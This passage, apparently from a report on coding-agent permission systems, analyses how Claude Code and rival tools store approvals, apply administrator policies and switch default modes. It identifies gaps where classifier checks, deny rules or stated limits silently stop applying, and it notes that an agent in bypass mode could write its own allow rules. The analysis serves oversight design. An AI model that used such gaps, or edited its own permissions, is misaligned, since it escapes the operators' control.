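Zed avoids two of the problems described above. A project can't turn on automatic approval, even if the user trusts it, and a rejected project value can't replace the user's own. This is less convenient for teams, which can't use the project file to give all their members the same automatic approval. Claude Code lets teams share allow rules and relies on the trust dialog to keep hostile rules out, so its operators have to keep track of a file that other people can edit.

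## Product documentation: approvals that are remembered

Rules in the local settings file often begin as answers to permission prompts. Each answer takes one keypress, and Claude Code may keep applying it long after the operator has forgotten it.

### What one click saves

Suppose an operator starts Claude Code in `packages/web`, a subfolder of a large repository. The model asks to run `npm test`, and the operator picks "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Claude Code adds an allow rule to `.claude/settings.local.json`, creating the file if there isn't one:

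```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"]
  }
}
```

The entry contains only a pattern, with no date and no indication of whether the operator thought about the command or just wanted to dismiss the prompt.

This file normally sits at the top of the repository, so a session in `packages/api` the next day reads it and runs `npm test` there without asking, even though that package may define a different test script.

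According to Anthropic, Claude Code sets git to ignore the file when it first creates it. This keeps personal approvals out of colleagues' copies of the repository. It also keeps the file out of the list of changes the operator reviews before a commit, so they have no reason to see it during ordinary work.

The rule also applies across git worktrees. A worktree is an extra working folder with its own files and branch that shares the main folder's history, and developers use worktrees to run several agents side by side. Anthropic notes that if the operator approves a command in one worktree, the approval applies in the main folder and every other worktree, and it remains after the operator deletes that worktree. A second clone of the repository has its own local file, so it starts without the rule.

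This matters most when a worktree contains someone else's code. Claude Code can create a worktree directly from a pull request, a proposed change that may come from a stranger. The rule the operator saved when approving their own project's tests matches only the text of the command, so in Manual mode the agent can run `npm test` in the new worktree without a prompt, even if the stranger wrote the test script. Claude Code also shows no trust dialog, because it applies the trust the operator gave the main folder.

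On Windows, and in a few other cases, Claude Code keeps the file in the folder where the session started, so an approval applies only to sessions that start in that folder. Before version 2.1.211, it did this everywhere. It still reads those older files, but only for sessions that start in the same folder. Except in those cases, if an operator approved `git push` in `packages/web` under an old version and `npm test` there under a new one, only the `npm test` approval also applies in other subfolders. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 described a command approval as permanent "per project directory and command", so someone who learned that rule would expect prompts in other subfolders that no longer appear.

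### Answers that cover more than one command

If the operator chooses "don't ask again" for a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five per compound command. It saves one rule for `git status && npm test`, because `git status` is read-only and doesn't need approval. It would save two for `npm test && git push origin docs`.

The `&&` in that second command means that the push runs only if the tests pass, but the saved rules don't keep that condition. The model can later request the push by itself, and the harness will run it without asking the operator again. Approving a command that moves into a folder outside the project can also add a rule for reading that folder.

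To limit surprises, Anthropic offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow, so some prompts offer only one-time approval. Broad rules also don't cover certain commands. For example, a saved `find *` rule doesn't cover a `find` command that deletes files.

Approval for file edits lasts until the session ends, and Claude Code doesn't write it to the settings file. On most prompts, operators can attach a comment to their answer, such as "leave the config alone". Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field of a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment, so an operator trying to back out could grant approval by accident.

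The table shows how long different answers last in a terminal session on macOS or Linux.

| Answer | How long it lasts | Where it applies |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| "Yes" | One action | That action only |
| Allow file edits for the session | Until the session ends | The session |
| "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Until the mode changes or the session ends | The session |
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command or web domain | Until someone removes the rule | The repository and its worktrees |
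| Accepting the warning about bypass mode | Indefinitely | All of the user's projects |

An operator who learns from file edits that approvals end with the session will be wrong about shell commands.

### Choices stored outside the rules

Claude Code also remembers choices that never become permission rules, so an operator who checks every rule can still miss them.

According to Anthropic's September 2026 documentation, the Visual Studio Code extension remembers the last mode the operator picked from its menu, if it was Manual, Edit automatically or Auto, and starts later conversations in that mode. This choice overrides the starting mode in the user's settings file, and even one in an administrator's. Pressing Shift+Tab, the equivalent action in the terminal, doesn't change the mode that new sessions start in.

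If a user picks Auto for a refactoring job on Friday, a new conversation on Monday will also start in Auto. Setting Manual in the user settings file won't change this. The user has to pick Manual from the menu or set the extension's `initialPermissionMode` option, which overrides the remembered choice.

The extension doesn't remember Plan or Bypass permissions between conversations. This is protective for Bypass, but it can leave an operator who chose Plan for caution with less protection, because their next conversation may start in Auto if they picked Auto the week before.

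The desktop app remembers a mode for each folder, again except Plan. If an operator chooses Accept edits for a folder, later sessions there start in that mode, even if the operator has since set a different default for the machine. Sessions in two folders on the same computer can therefore start in different modes with the same settings files.

The first time a user starts an interactive session in bypass mode, Claude Code shows a warning and prompts them to accept responsibility for unchecked actions. It saves the acceptance in the user settings and doesn't show the prompt again in any project. Claude Code also refuses to start background sessions in bypass mode until the user has accepted. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, a background session stays in bypass mode if the program supervising it restarts it.

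Auto mode asks a similar one-time question when the agent's file tools first try to read something outside the working folders. If the operator answers "keep allowing", Claude Code records the answer and doesn't ask again. If they choose to block such reads, it saves the block in the user settings, where it applies in every later session and mode. An operator who meant to protect one folder may not realise that this block is why the agent later can't read files in a neighbouring project.

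### Old rules that return in Manual mode

A stored rule can also have no effect for months and then start working again. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules so that they can't bypass the classifier, and it restores them afterwards. The suspended rules include `Bash(*)` and rules for running any Python command, running package scripts, and starting further agents.

Suppose an operator wrote some data-processing scripts in the spring and added the rule `Bash(python*)` to avoid prompts. In August their sessions began to open in auto mode, and the classifier has reviewed their Python commands ever since. In October they have to work on a customer database. They want to check each step themselves, so they press Shift+Tab, and the status bar changes to "manual mode on".

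Their local file also has the narrow rule `Bash(npm test)`. With no other rules that match, the switch has these effects:

| Action | In auto mode | In Manual mode |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Edit a file in the working folder | Runs | Prompt |
| `git push` | Classifier decides | Prompt |
| `npm test` | Runs | Runs |
| `python migrate.py` | Classifier decides | Runs |

Manual mode gives the operator the extra control they wanted over edits and pushes, but less control over Python, because the old rule is active again and the classifier no longer reviews anything. The classifier blocks production database migrations by default, so if `migrate.py` performs one, auto mode would probably have stopped it, while Manual mode runs it without asking for approval.

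The prompts that do appear may make the error harder to notice. Each edit now waits for approval, so the user can see that Manual mode is on and may conclude that the agent asks before every action. The user would have to notice that prompts for one kind of command are missing, and the crew at Schiphol failed to notice a similar absence.

Restoring the rules is defensible because the operator never deleted them, and a mode switch that permanently erased settings would cause other surprises. But the operator chose the rule to avoid a prompt for every script, and switched to Manual months later because they wanted those prompts. An ask rule for Python commands would cause a prompt in both modes, but the operator has to remember the old rule to know that they need one.

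This case has probably become more common now that Anthropic has made auto mode the usual starting mode, because an operator who rarely leaves auto mode gets few reminders of the broad rules they saved earlier. The set of suspended rules has also changed. Before version 2.1.236, Claude Code did not suspend rules for Monitor, a tool that runs shell commands, so a rule allowing the whole tool let its commands skip the classifier.

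### Limits stated in conversation

In auto mode, the classifier blocks actions that break a limit the operator has stated, such as "wait until I review before deploying", until the operator lifts it in a later message. The limit still applies if the model decides that the review has happened.

But the limit exists only in the conversation, which the harness compacts, or condenses, when it grows too long. Here is how "don't push" could fail:

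1. At nine in the morning, the operator writes "fix the login bug, but don't push".
2. At ten, the agent tries to push. The classifier finds the instruction in the conversation and blocks the push.
3. By noon the session has produced a great deal of text. The harness compacts the conversation, and the message with the instruction drops out.
4. The agent finishes and tries to push again. The classifier finds no objection, and its default rules allow pushes to the repository's ordinary branches.

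The operator may never have thought of the compaction as a change in permissions. They had set a limit, watched it work at ten o'clock, and had good reason to think it still held.

A remembered approval can stop the classifier from enforcing a limit the user stated in the conversation, even without compaction. If the local file has an allow rule for `git push *`, the push runs before the classifier can check it against the user's instruction "don't push". The model will probably still follow the instruction, but no separate check enforces it. This is inferred from the order of checks that Anthropic documents, and a test with such a rule in place would be needed to confirm it.

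Claude Code makes approvals easier to save than refusals. Its prompt for `npm test` lets the operator save an approval, but "No" refuses only that one request. A limit typed into the conversation lasts, at most, as long as the conversation. To make a refusal permanent, the operator has to write a deny rule. Over a year of ordinary use, this would tend to widen what the agent may do without asking, even if the operator refused as often as they approved.

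### How other products store approvals

Other coding agents divide approvals along similar lines, but an "always" answer can cover one command, one tool or every project on the machine.

| Product | What a saved answer can cover | Where the product keeps it | How long it lasts |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code | A command pattern or web domain | Local settings file | Until removed |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | A command or its prefix, a web host, a file or folder | User settings, for commands and web hosts | Until removed |
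| Cursor's command-line agent | The approved action, such as fetching from one web domain | Global configuration file | Until removed |
| Zed | A pattern or a whole tool | Settings file | Until removed |
| Kilo Code | A command or pattern | Configuration file | Until removed |
| GitLab Duo | One exact call, or wider use of a tool | GitLab's server | Until the session ends |

In Visual Studio Code, choosing "Always Allow" for a Copilot terminal command saves the approval in the user's settings, so it isn't limited to the current repository. Someone used to Claude Code could approve `npm run build` expecting the approval to cover one project, and find that Copilot runs it without asking in all of them. Microsoft also lets users save approvals for file edits, either for one file or for the whole repository, whereas in Claude Code these approvals expire at the end of the session. Agents running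 on a remote machine have separate approvals, which the user's local settings don't affect.

Microsoft describes presets for OpenAI's Codex in the same editor that set limits for a whole session. Default Permissions makes the agent ask before it uses the internet or goes outside the workspace, Auto-Review sends those requests to an automatic reviewer, and Full Access lets the agent do both without asking. Choosing a preset is more like choosing a Claude Code mode than saving an answer about one command.

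Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes prompts that can save refusals as well as approvals, so Zed avoids Claude Code's imbalance between the two. But Zed offers to save a pattern only if it can safely extract one from the request. For a complicated shell command, the remaining "always" choice covers the entire terminal tool, except for commands that other rules catch. Claude Code offers only a one-time approval when it can't show what a lasting one would allow. Zed's approach avoids more prompts, but a single click can create a much broader rule.

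Kilo Code is a coding agent for editors and the command line. Its *Auto-Approving Actions* warns that the program reads a project's rules when it first loads the workspace and doesn't reread them for each prompt. If a user deletes an allow rule from the project file mid-session, Kilo Code will still run matching actions until the user reloads the editor or starts a new session. Changes to the global file take effect without a reload, so a user who has tested those could easily assume that changes to the project file do too.

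In *Cli*, a May 2026 bug report on Cursor's forum, a user described choosing "Always allow" for a web domain in Cursor's agent and getting the same prompt on the next run. Cursor had saved the approval to its global settings file, but the project had its own file with a permissions section. When Cursor combined the two files, the project's list of allowed actions replaced the global list, even if the project's list was empty, so the new approval had no effect. A Cursor employee confirmed that approvals were saved only to the global file and agreed to log the problem.

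Inside that project, the error restricted the agent, and the repeated prompt made it obvious. But any project without its own permissions section would pick up the approval from the global file, so a user who kept clicking "Always allow" in one project was changing what the agent could do in others. If a colleague later deleted the project's permissions section, every approval that had seemed to fail would take effect there at once. The staff member suggested adding the entry to the project file by hand or running the agent with project configuration turned off. Turning off project configuration would also turn off any deny rules the project had.

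### GitLab's unfinished plan

GitLab, which hosts software projects, has published its design work for remembering approvals in its agent, Duo. The work shows how choices about storage and matching affect each other.

GitLab's early design, *Remember command/tool approvals*, stored each approval in a file on the user's machine, with the exact arguments and the time of approval, and applied it for one session. Approving `npm install` would not cover `npm install` with a package name added. GitLab tried local files but then moved approvals to its server because it judged that storing them locally might create security vulnerabilities, according to its *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*.

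GitLab doesn't explain the danger there, but an obvious one is that an agent able to edit files might edit its own approvals. To guard against this, Claude Code protects its `.claude` folder, so most modes don't automatically approve changes to it, but bypass mode does. An agent could add an allow rule during a bypass session, and the rule would still apply when the operator returned to Manual mode.

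Exact matching also caused many prompts, since any small difference in a command required a new approval. GitLab's *Enable tool approval with wildcard/pattern approvals* added an option to approve every use of a tool for the session, to reduce what GitLab calls approval fatigue. How long an approval lasts matters more when it covers more uses of a tool.

*Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* describes GitLab's plan to read approvals from a file in the user's home folder at the start of each session. A user would have been able to allow `npm *` but require a prompt for `npm publish *`. GitLab has since paused this work.

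The plan goes back to using a file on the user's machine, which raises the earlier security concern again. GitLab limits what the file can do by letting an organisation's rules override it and by preventing approvals sent from the user's machine from loosening an organisation's requirement to ask or refuse. This protects organisations that have set such rules, but does little for users whose organisations haven't. GitLab left a shared project file out of the plan because it considers its existing project-level controls enough. Leaving it out would prevent a colleague from changing Duo users' permissions by editing a file in the repository.

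### Whether approvals should expire

GitLab argues that developers repeat the same commands all day, and that asking again in each session adds friction "without any security benefit" if the user has already deliberately decided to trust the tool. Remembering approvals may also improve safety, because an operator can read three prompts in a morning but will probably start approving them by reflex if there are sixty. Anthropic's finding that users approve nearly all prompts is consistent with this, although most of those requests may have been harmless.

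A saved approval isn't always deliberate. Some people choose "don't ask again" after thinking about the command, and others do so because the prompt has interrupted them for the fifth time, but the saved rule is the same. Even a careful decision can become outdated, because the test script can change, the repository can gain access to a live database, and the operator can forget the rule exists. Perhaps for similar reasons, GitLab's *UX Proposal* treats each run of an automated task as "a fresh consent moment" and doesn't save the user's approvals, though it leaves room for saved ones later.

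If approvals expired at the end of every session, a developer who starts five sessions a day and uses eight routine commands in each would answer 40 extra prompts a day, or 800 in a month of 20 working days. If approvals lasted 30 days, the same developer would answer about eight a month. The session limit could easily backfire by teaching people to approve without reading or by driving them to bypass mode, which shows almost no prompts.

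The products compared here offer approvals that end with the session and approvals that last until someone removes them, with little in between. Approvals that expire after a period of disuse would fit the problem better than either. The operator sees `npm test` run without a prompt every day, so they would learn nothing from being asked again. The Python rule from the spring, by contrast, had no effect for months, and one prompt in October would have reminded the operator that it existed. To apply such a limit, the harness would have to record when each rule last approved something. Claude Code's saved rule has no date field, while GitLab's early design at least recorded when the user gave each approval.

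## Product documentation: policies set by administrators

Operators can find and delete approvals they saved themselves, but not a managed policy, which an administrator writes. The policy overrides the operator's own settings, and a new version can arrive in the middle of a session.

### How a policy reaches a machine

Anthropic supports four ways of delivering a policy to Claude Code. The table lists them from highest to lowest priority and shows when Claude Code checks each one, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* as of August 2026.

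| Route | Where the policy is | When Claude Code checks it |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Server | Anthropic's servers; the organisation's owner edits it in a web console | At startup, then hourly |
| Device management | A macOS profile or the machine-wide Windows registry, where the company's device-management software puts it | At startup, then every 30 minutes |
| System file | `managed-settings.json` in a system folder | At startup and when the file changes |
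| User registry | A part of the Windows registry that the user can edit | At startup, then every 30 minutes |

If several teams share the system file, each can put its settings in a separate file in a folder beside it. Claude Code merges these files in alphabetical order. It combines lists of rules, but where a setting takes a single value, it uses the one from the later file. A starting mode in `20-security.json` therefore replaces one in `10-tools.json`.

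Policies from different routes don't merge by default. Claude Code uses the highest-priority source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores almost everything in the others. Suppose a security team has installed a system file with deny rules for production credentials. Later, a colleague uses the web console for the first time, to set how long Claude Code keeps old session files. That setting is unrelated to permissions, but the console outranks the system file, so the deny rules stop applying on every machine that fetches the new policy. Claude Code gives no warning, though the `/status` command lists the skipped source.

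Since version 2.1.242, an administrator can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead. It then combines their rules and applies the strictest value of each lock. Merging also brings in allow rules from lower sources, so Anthropic advises it only if administrators control all of those sources.

### What a policy can change

A policy can set the starting mode and still let operators switch to another. It can also remove auto or bypass mode. Anthropic explains that if the organisation has turned auto mode off, the first option for approving a plan becomes "Yes, auto-accept edits". An operator who selects it out of habit will still get prompts for most shell commands.

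Policies can add permission rules and instructions for the auto mode classifier. Claude Code combines the added rules with the operator's own. One classifier setting sends every shell command for review, including commands that a saved rule such as `Bash(npm test)` would approve. The saved rule then has no effect in auto mode but still works in Manual mode.

Some policy settings widen what the agent may do. According to Anthropic's settings reference, an administrator can make bypass mode the starting mode and suppress the warning that normally precedes it. An operator in that organisation could then run an agent with almost no checks without being warned of the risk.

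The most far-reaching permission setting is `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`. It makes Claude Code ignore the permission rules in the user, project and local files, remove the "don't ask again" choices from prompts, and stop saving new rules. This short policy uses it:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
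}
```

The `.env` file in many projects contains passwords and access keys. Suppose the operator already has an allow rule for `npm test`, an ask rule for `git push *` and a deny rule for `npm publish *`. The policy changes their effective permissions as follows:

| Action | Manual, before | Manual, after | Auto, before | Auto, after |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Read `.env` | Runs | Refused | Runs | Refused |
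| `npm test` | Runs | Prompt | Runs | Classifier decides |
| `git push` | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Classifier decides |
| `npm publish` | Refused | Prompt | Refused | Classifier decides |

The first two rows show the tighter control the administrator wanted. In the last two, a cautious operator loses protection. The operator had made it impossible for the agent to publish a package, but now only a prompt or a classifier can stop it. In auto mode, the agent may also push without asking, which the operator's ask rule used to prevent.

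The missing "don't ask again" choice suggests only that approvals have become harder to save. The operator would have to check the rules in force with `/permissions` to discover that the deny rule no longer applies. They can restore the rule for one session with a launch flag, because Claude Code still honours deny rules from the command line. Anthropic advises administrators who use the setting to put the deny and ask rules they rely on into the policy, but this doesn't help with rules that individual operators wrote and the administrator has never seen.

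### When a change takes effect

Most policy changes reach sessions that are already running. If an administrator turns off auto mode in the web console at 10:00, a session that last checked at 9:55 can continue in auto mode until 10:55. It then switches to Manual and shows the message "auto mode disabled by settings".

Before version 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended, even if an administrator disabled the mode. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (2026) lists the change among the bug fixes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, whose agent worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. Under the old behaviour, if an administrator had disabled auto mode at 11 p.m., the agent would have stayed in it for six more hours. Under the new behaviour, the agent would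 probably stop at the first command that needs approval and wait until morning.

That switch to Manual may also loosen a control, because it restores the broad allow rules that, according to Anthropic, auto mode sets aside. If the engineer had once saved a rule allowing all Python commands, disabling auto mode should let the agent run any Python script without a prompt and without the classifier check that had been the only review of those scripts. Also setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` would prevent this, since Claude Code would then ignore the engineer's Python rule.

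On a new machine, a session can start before Claude Code has fetched the server policy, so it runs briefly without that policy's restrictions. If the fetch fails, Claude Code warns the operator and continues without the server policy, though it still applies any policy on the device. Later sessions start with a saved copy. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, administrators can require a fresh copy before every session, but then nobody can start Claude Code when the server is unreachable.

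Operators in interactive sessions must approve some settings that arrive from the server, such as hooks, and Claude Code exits if they refuse. Anthropic's list of settings that need approval doesn't include permission rules or modes. An operator would therefore see a dialog if their employer added a script that runs after every edit, but not if it added an allow rule for `git push`.

*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*, a copy of the release notes for that version, lists a fix for a bug that made Claude Code permanently record consent to server settings in non-interactive runs without ever showing the operator this dialog.

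### How administrators lose track of a policy

Administrators can also have outdated beliefs about permissions, and one person's mistake may affect a whole company. On Windows, Claude Code stopped reading its policy file from `C:\ProgramData\ClaudeCode` at version 2.1.75, and Anthropic told administrators to move the file to `C:\Program Files\ClaudeCode`. If an administrator missed that instruction, the old file may still be on every machine, with the right contents but no effect. The update would then have given operators more permissions while the administrator still believed the policy restricted them.

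A policy can also be in the right place and contain a mistake. Claude Code deals with most mistakes field by field, so that one error doesn't disable the rest of the policy. These are the results Anthropic documented in late November 2026:

| Problem | What Claude Code does |
| :-- | :-- |
| One malformed deny rule | Skips that rule with a warning and applies the rest |
| A deny list it can't read at all | Withholds the policy's allow rules until someone fixes the list |
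| An invalid value for `disableAutoMode` | Turns auto mode off |
| An invalid starting mode | Uses Manual |
| An invalid minimum version | Drops the requirement |
| A system file that isn't valid JSON | Refuses to start |
| A system file that the operating system won't let it read, with no other administrator policy available | Starts without the policy |

Most of these choices are protective, but if a deny rule is malformed, the file it was meant to protect stays exposed. Claude Code lists the bad entry in a dialog when an interactive session starts. The operator sees this dialog but can't edit the policy, and may assume someone else is dealing with it.

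The web console checks a server policy for problems. If it finds any, the save button changes to "Update with errors", but the administrator can still save the policy. Anthropic acknowledges that the checker can lag behind new releases and flag valid settings. This gives administrators a reason to disregard its warnings.

Claude Code's response to mistakes in system files has changed. In August, if a system file had a misplaced comma, Claude Code reported the error, ignored that file's settings and carried on with any other sources. This could leave operators with too much freedom for weeks if nobody acted on the report. By late November, the same mistake prevented Claude Code from starting. That stops everyone's work, so the administrator will find out quickly.

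Some sessions never receive a policy that the administrator thinks covers everyone. A server policy set in the company's Claude account doesn't reach an automated job that signs in with an API key from Anthropic's separate developer console. It usually doesn't reach a session that an operator has connected to another model provider either. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud can't read a policy file on an employee's laptop.

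Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent about whether administrators can set separate server policies for different groups of employees. According to the page on server-managed settings, they cannot, but according to the page on managed settings, they can on Enterprise plans.

### A policy that widened permissions: Garner Health

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026. It connected the agent to core systems including Salesforce and Snowflake, which hold customer records and company data. According to Vorwerck, Garner at first managed permissions with hand-curated lists of approved commands, and Claude Code rejected commands that combined several steps. Garner then used a managed policy to make auto mode the default.

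After that change, an employee who had learned in February that Claude Code asks before running most commands would have had outdated information. The status bar shows the new mode, but someone in sales or customer support may not know what "auto mode on" permits.

Auto mode has since become the built-in default, but a policy like Garner's still matters because an employee's user file can override the built-in default but not a managed one. An employee under such a policy who saves Manual in that file will find that their next terminal session still opens in auto mode. They have to choose Manual every time, with a launch flag or Shift+Tab. Anyone who saves the setting once and assumes it worked will expect prompts that don't appear.

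Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, added one restriction by configuring auto mode not to approve actions that contact other people, such as sending emails or Slack messages. Vorwerck reports that employees are relieved that they no longer have to watch their agents for hours. This account comes from a customer story on Anthropic's own site, which gives no figures on how many employees noticed the new default or on what the classifier approved that they would have refused.

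### Administrator controls in other products

Other coding agents also give administrators some control, but it may not be equally binding in every agent. OpenAI's Codex has an administrator file, `requirements.toml`, which PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* presents as the counterpart of Claude Code's policy file. If an administrator instead puts a limit in Codex's system-wide settings, it is only a default, which higher-ranking settings can override.

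Blocking a Copilot permission level in Visual Studio Code has much the same effect as removing a mode from Claude Code. Gemini CLI's administrator file was weaker, because operators could override some of its settings with a launch flag. An administrator who switched from Claude Code to Gemini CLI might think operators couldn't override a limit when they could.

### Who should set the limits

Central control is useful because one person can consider a dangerous command carefully and block it for everyone, whereas operators who answer prompts all day tend to approve them. An organisation may also have obligations that individual operators don't. Engineers at Nuro disliked approving every command, but the company considered letting them skip the checks entirely too great a security and legal risk.

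Magnussen argues that when everyone works in a similar way, a company can see what happens. He told Vorwerck it would be "very dangerous" to let employees build their own workflows with no records of what their agents did. Garner's standard workflows and monitoring gave him more confidence. His argument supports shared rules, but only if someone reads the records and corrects the policy.

The objection is that the person supervising the agent no longer sets its limits, even though they usually know the most about the task. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for much of his work but leaves it when a session touches production infrastructure, so that he can check each tool call himself. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. He can do this only if company policy allows it. A managed setting added in version 2.1.319 blocks every action that would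 otherwise cause a prompt, so he would have no prompts to review.

Dividing control between administrators and operators can also lead each to rely on a check that the other isn't doing. The administrator may permit auto mode on the assumption that operators watch sensitive work, while the operators watch less closely because they assume company policy blocks anything serious. This can happen even when the harness works as documented.

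Anthropic could reduce this conflict by having Claude Code treat deny rules differently from allow rules. An administrator has good reason to ignore an operator's broad allow rule, but much less reason to ignore a deny rule. Anthropic already makes an exception for deny rules from the command line, which still apply under `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` because they can only restrict the agent. Extending that exception to deny rules in the operator's own settings file would have kept the ban on `npm publish` in the earlier example. The administrator would still decide what runs without a prompt. The drawback is that an old, forgotten deny rule could interrupt an automated job, and support staff would then have one more file to check.

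## Release records: defaults that change with an update

An operator with no managed policy, settings files or saved approvals still depends on the built-in default, which the vendor can change. In March 2026, Claude Code's auto mode was an experimental feature that developers had to turn on. By the end of September, almost every interactive session started in it unless the operator had chosen otherwise.

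### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23 March, in versions 2.1.83 to 2.1.85. At first, only Team plan customers could use it, and an administrator had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Developers then had to launch Claude Code with `--enable-auto-mode` and press Shift+Tab to reach the mode. At the time, Anthropic described asking before every file write and shell command as "a safe default" and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

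Over the following months Anthropic removed these conditions. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) and from weekly notes such as Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.228* (2026) gives the release date of that version.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Change |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 16 April | 2.1.111 | Max subscribers get auto mode, and nobody needs the launch flag |
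| 18–22 May | 2.1.143 to 2.1.149 | Pro subscribers get auto mode |
| 1–5 June | 2.1.158 | Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can opt in |
| July | 2.1.207 | Those customers no longer have to opt in |
| 11 August | 2.1.228 | First version that can start in auto mode by default, except on native Windows |
| 14 August | | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
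| 25–28 September | 2.1.283 and probably 2.1.284 | The default reaches the remaining plans and providers |

Until August, operators had to select auto mode themselves. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the starting mode on Pro, Max and Team a week later. It delayed the change for Enterprise, API and cloud-provider customers so that their administrators could review it. Anthropic planned to move these customers within about a month, but the move took seven weeks.

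The date of that last step is unclear. Anthropic's documentation identifies it by version, 2.1.283, while the Anthropic changelog lists changes by day without version numbers. The change listed under 25 September undoes something from version 2.1.282, so it is probably part of 2.1.283, but it applies only to sessions that go through another provider or have telemetry (usage reporting) turned off. The change for "every plan and provider" appears under 28 September. An administrator checking how an Enterprise session started on 26 September would reach different conclusions from the two documents.

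Claude Code was the first product to change. On 22 October, Anthropic added a note that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic said in the same note that the safety data it had published in August was specifically for Claude Code. Less published evidence therefore supports the change in the other apps, although Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products.

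### Who moved and who stayed

Operators who had never set a starting mode moved to the new default automatically. Some had never thought about the setting, while others preferred Manual and had seen no reason to write it in a file because it was already the default. Claude Code could not distinguish the two groups because their settings looked the same.

Operators whose personal settings file named another mode kept that mode, and Claude Code showed them a one-time prompt to switch to auto mode. If they declined, their file did not change. The prompt appeared only if no other settings file set a mode, and at first only on the Pro, Max and Team plans. From 29 September, it also appeared for people who used other providers or had turned telemetry off.

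The update changed nothing for users whose administrator had already set a default in managed settings. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* reported that defaults already set by users or their organisations would not change automatically. That is mostly right, but a project file that sets `auto` can still override a personal choice of Manual.

For the first two weeks, an operator could apparently answer the one-time question by accident while trying to send a request. On 28 August, Anthropic changed the question to wait until the operator had sent or cleared whatever they were typing, "so the Enter that sends your prompt can't answer them". If an earlier accidental keypress accepted the offer, the operator's personal file would now contain `auto`, and anyone who read it later would take it for a deliberate choice.

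Those who moved automatically got a notice instead. In a terminal, it appears only once, and a few screens of output will push it out of view. In Visual Studio Code, according to Anthropic, it is a card on the new-conversation screen that stays until the operator dismisses it. Both link to the documentation on permission modes. The card is much harder to miss, but dismissing it doesn't show that the operator read it.

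Release summaries were not much help either. Tech Dev Notes describes 2.1.228 as a patch release, and its one-sentence summary covers device tools, subagents and visual polish but not permissions. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.228* does list a change to the notice itself, the removal of a warning that auto mode sessions cost slightly more. Anthropic had stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the classifier.

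### How Claude Code works out the default

Claude Code calculates its built-in default again for each new session. The calculation depends partly on feature flags, which are switches on Anthropic's servers that let the company turn a feature on or off without releasing a new version. Flags probably explain why 2.1.228 came out on 11 August but the new default began on the 14th. If so, an operator who updated on the 11th would have had Manual for three more days and then auto mode, without installing another update.

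For a terminal session with no launch flag and no mode in any settings file, the September documentation gives this order. The first line that applies sets the mode.

1. The version is older than 2.1.228, or 2.1.233 on native Windows: Manual.
2. Any settings file turns auto mode off with `disableAutoMode`: Manual.
3. The session doesn't fetch feature flags: Manual.
4. It is the first session after an upgrade to a version that adds the new default: Manual.
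5. It is a non-interactive run, such as `claude -p`: Manual.
6. It goes through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock: Manual.
7. The operator is on a Pro, Max or Team plan: auto.
8. The operator is on an Enterprise plan or uses an API key: Manual.

A session that should start in auto mode starts in Manual if auto mode isn't available, for instance because the chosen model doesn't support it or Anthropic has temporarily turned it off remotely. Two sessions with the same version and the same files can therefore start in different modes on different days.

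Because of the fourth line, even a careful operator can reach the wrong conclusion. An operator on the Pro plan might read about the new default in late August and check whether it applies to them by updating from an old version and starting a session straight away. The status bar reads "manual mode on", and a permission prompt appears when the agent tries to run `npm test`. The operator concludes that the default hasn't reached them and stops thinking about it.

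Their next session starts in auto mode. The notice also appears then, because this is the first session that the new default has started in auto, but by now they have stopped looking for a change. Their belief is out of date, and it is harder to correct than most because they tested it. The test was accurate for the session in which they ran it, but they would have had to start a second session to see the new default.

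A fresh installation was less predictable, because the first session could start in auto mode if the flags arrived in time. If they hadn't arrived, the Visual Studio Code extension ignored every settings file when it chose the starting mode. After an update, a user who had set accept-edits mode in their personal settings file could open a conversation, find it in Manual mode and look for an error in the file, even though the file was correct.

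The calculation has become simpler for interactive sessions since late September. The table compares the September rules with those Anthropic documented in late November, again with no mode set.

| Session | September | Late November |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Pro, Max or Team plan | Auto | Auto |
| The same plans with telemetry turned off | Manual | Auto |
| Enterprise plan | Manual | Auto, unless the organisation has the health-privacy configuration |
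| Amazon Bedrock or another cloud provider | Manual | Auto, if the model supports it |
| `claude -p` | Manual | Manual |
| A settings file sets `disableAutoMode` | Manual | Manual |

The second row concerns a side effect of turning telemetry off, which also stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags. In September, this privacy choice kept people in Manual mode until the 25th, when it stopped having that effect. Someone who had turned telemetry off years earlier would have had no reason to connect it with permissions, before or after that date. Sessions without flags now start in auto mode as well, so upgrading probably no longer causes an unexpected change of mode, though an operator who updates from a version released in the summer should still double-check the starting mode.

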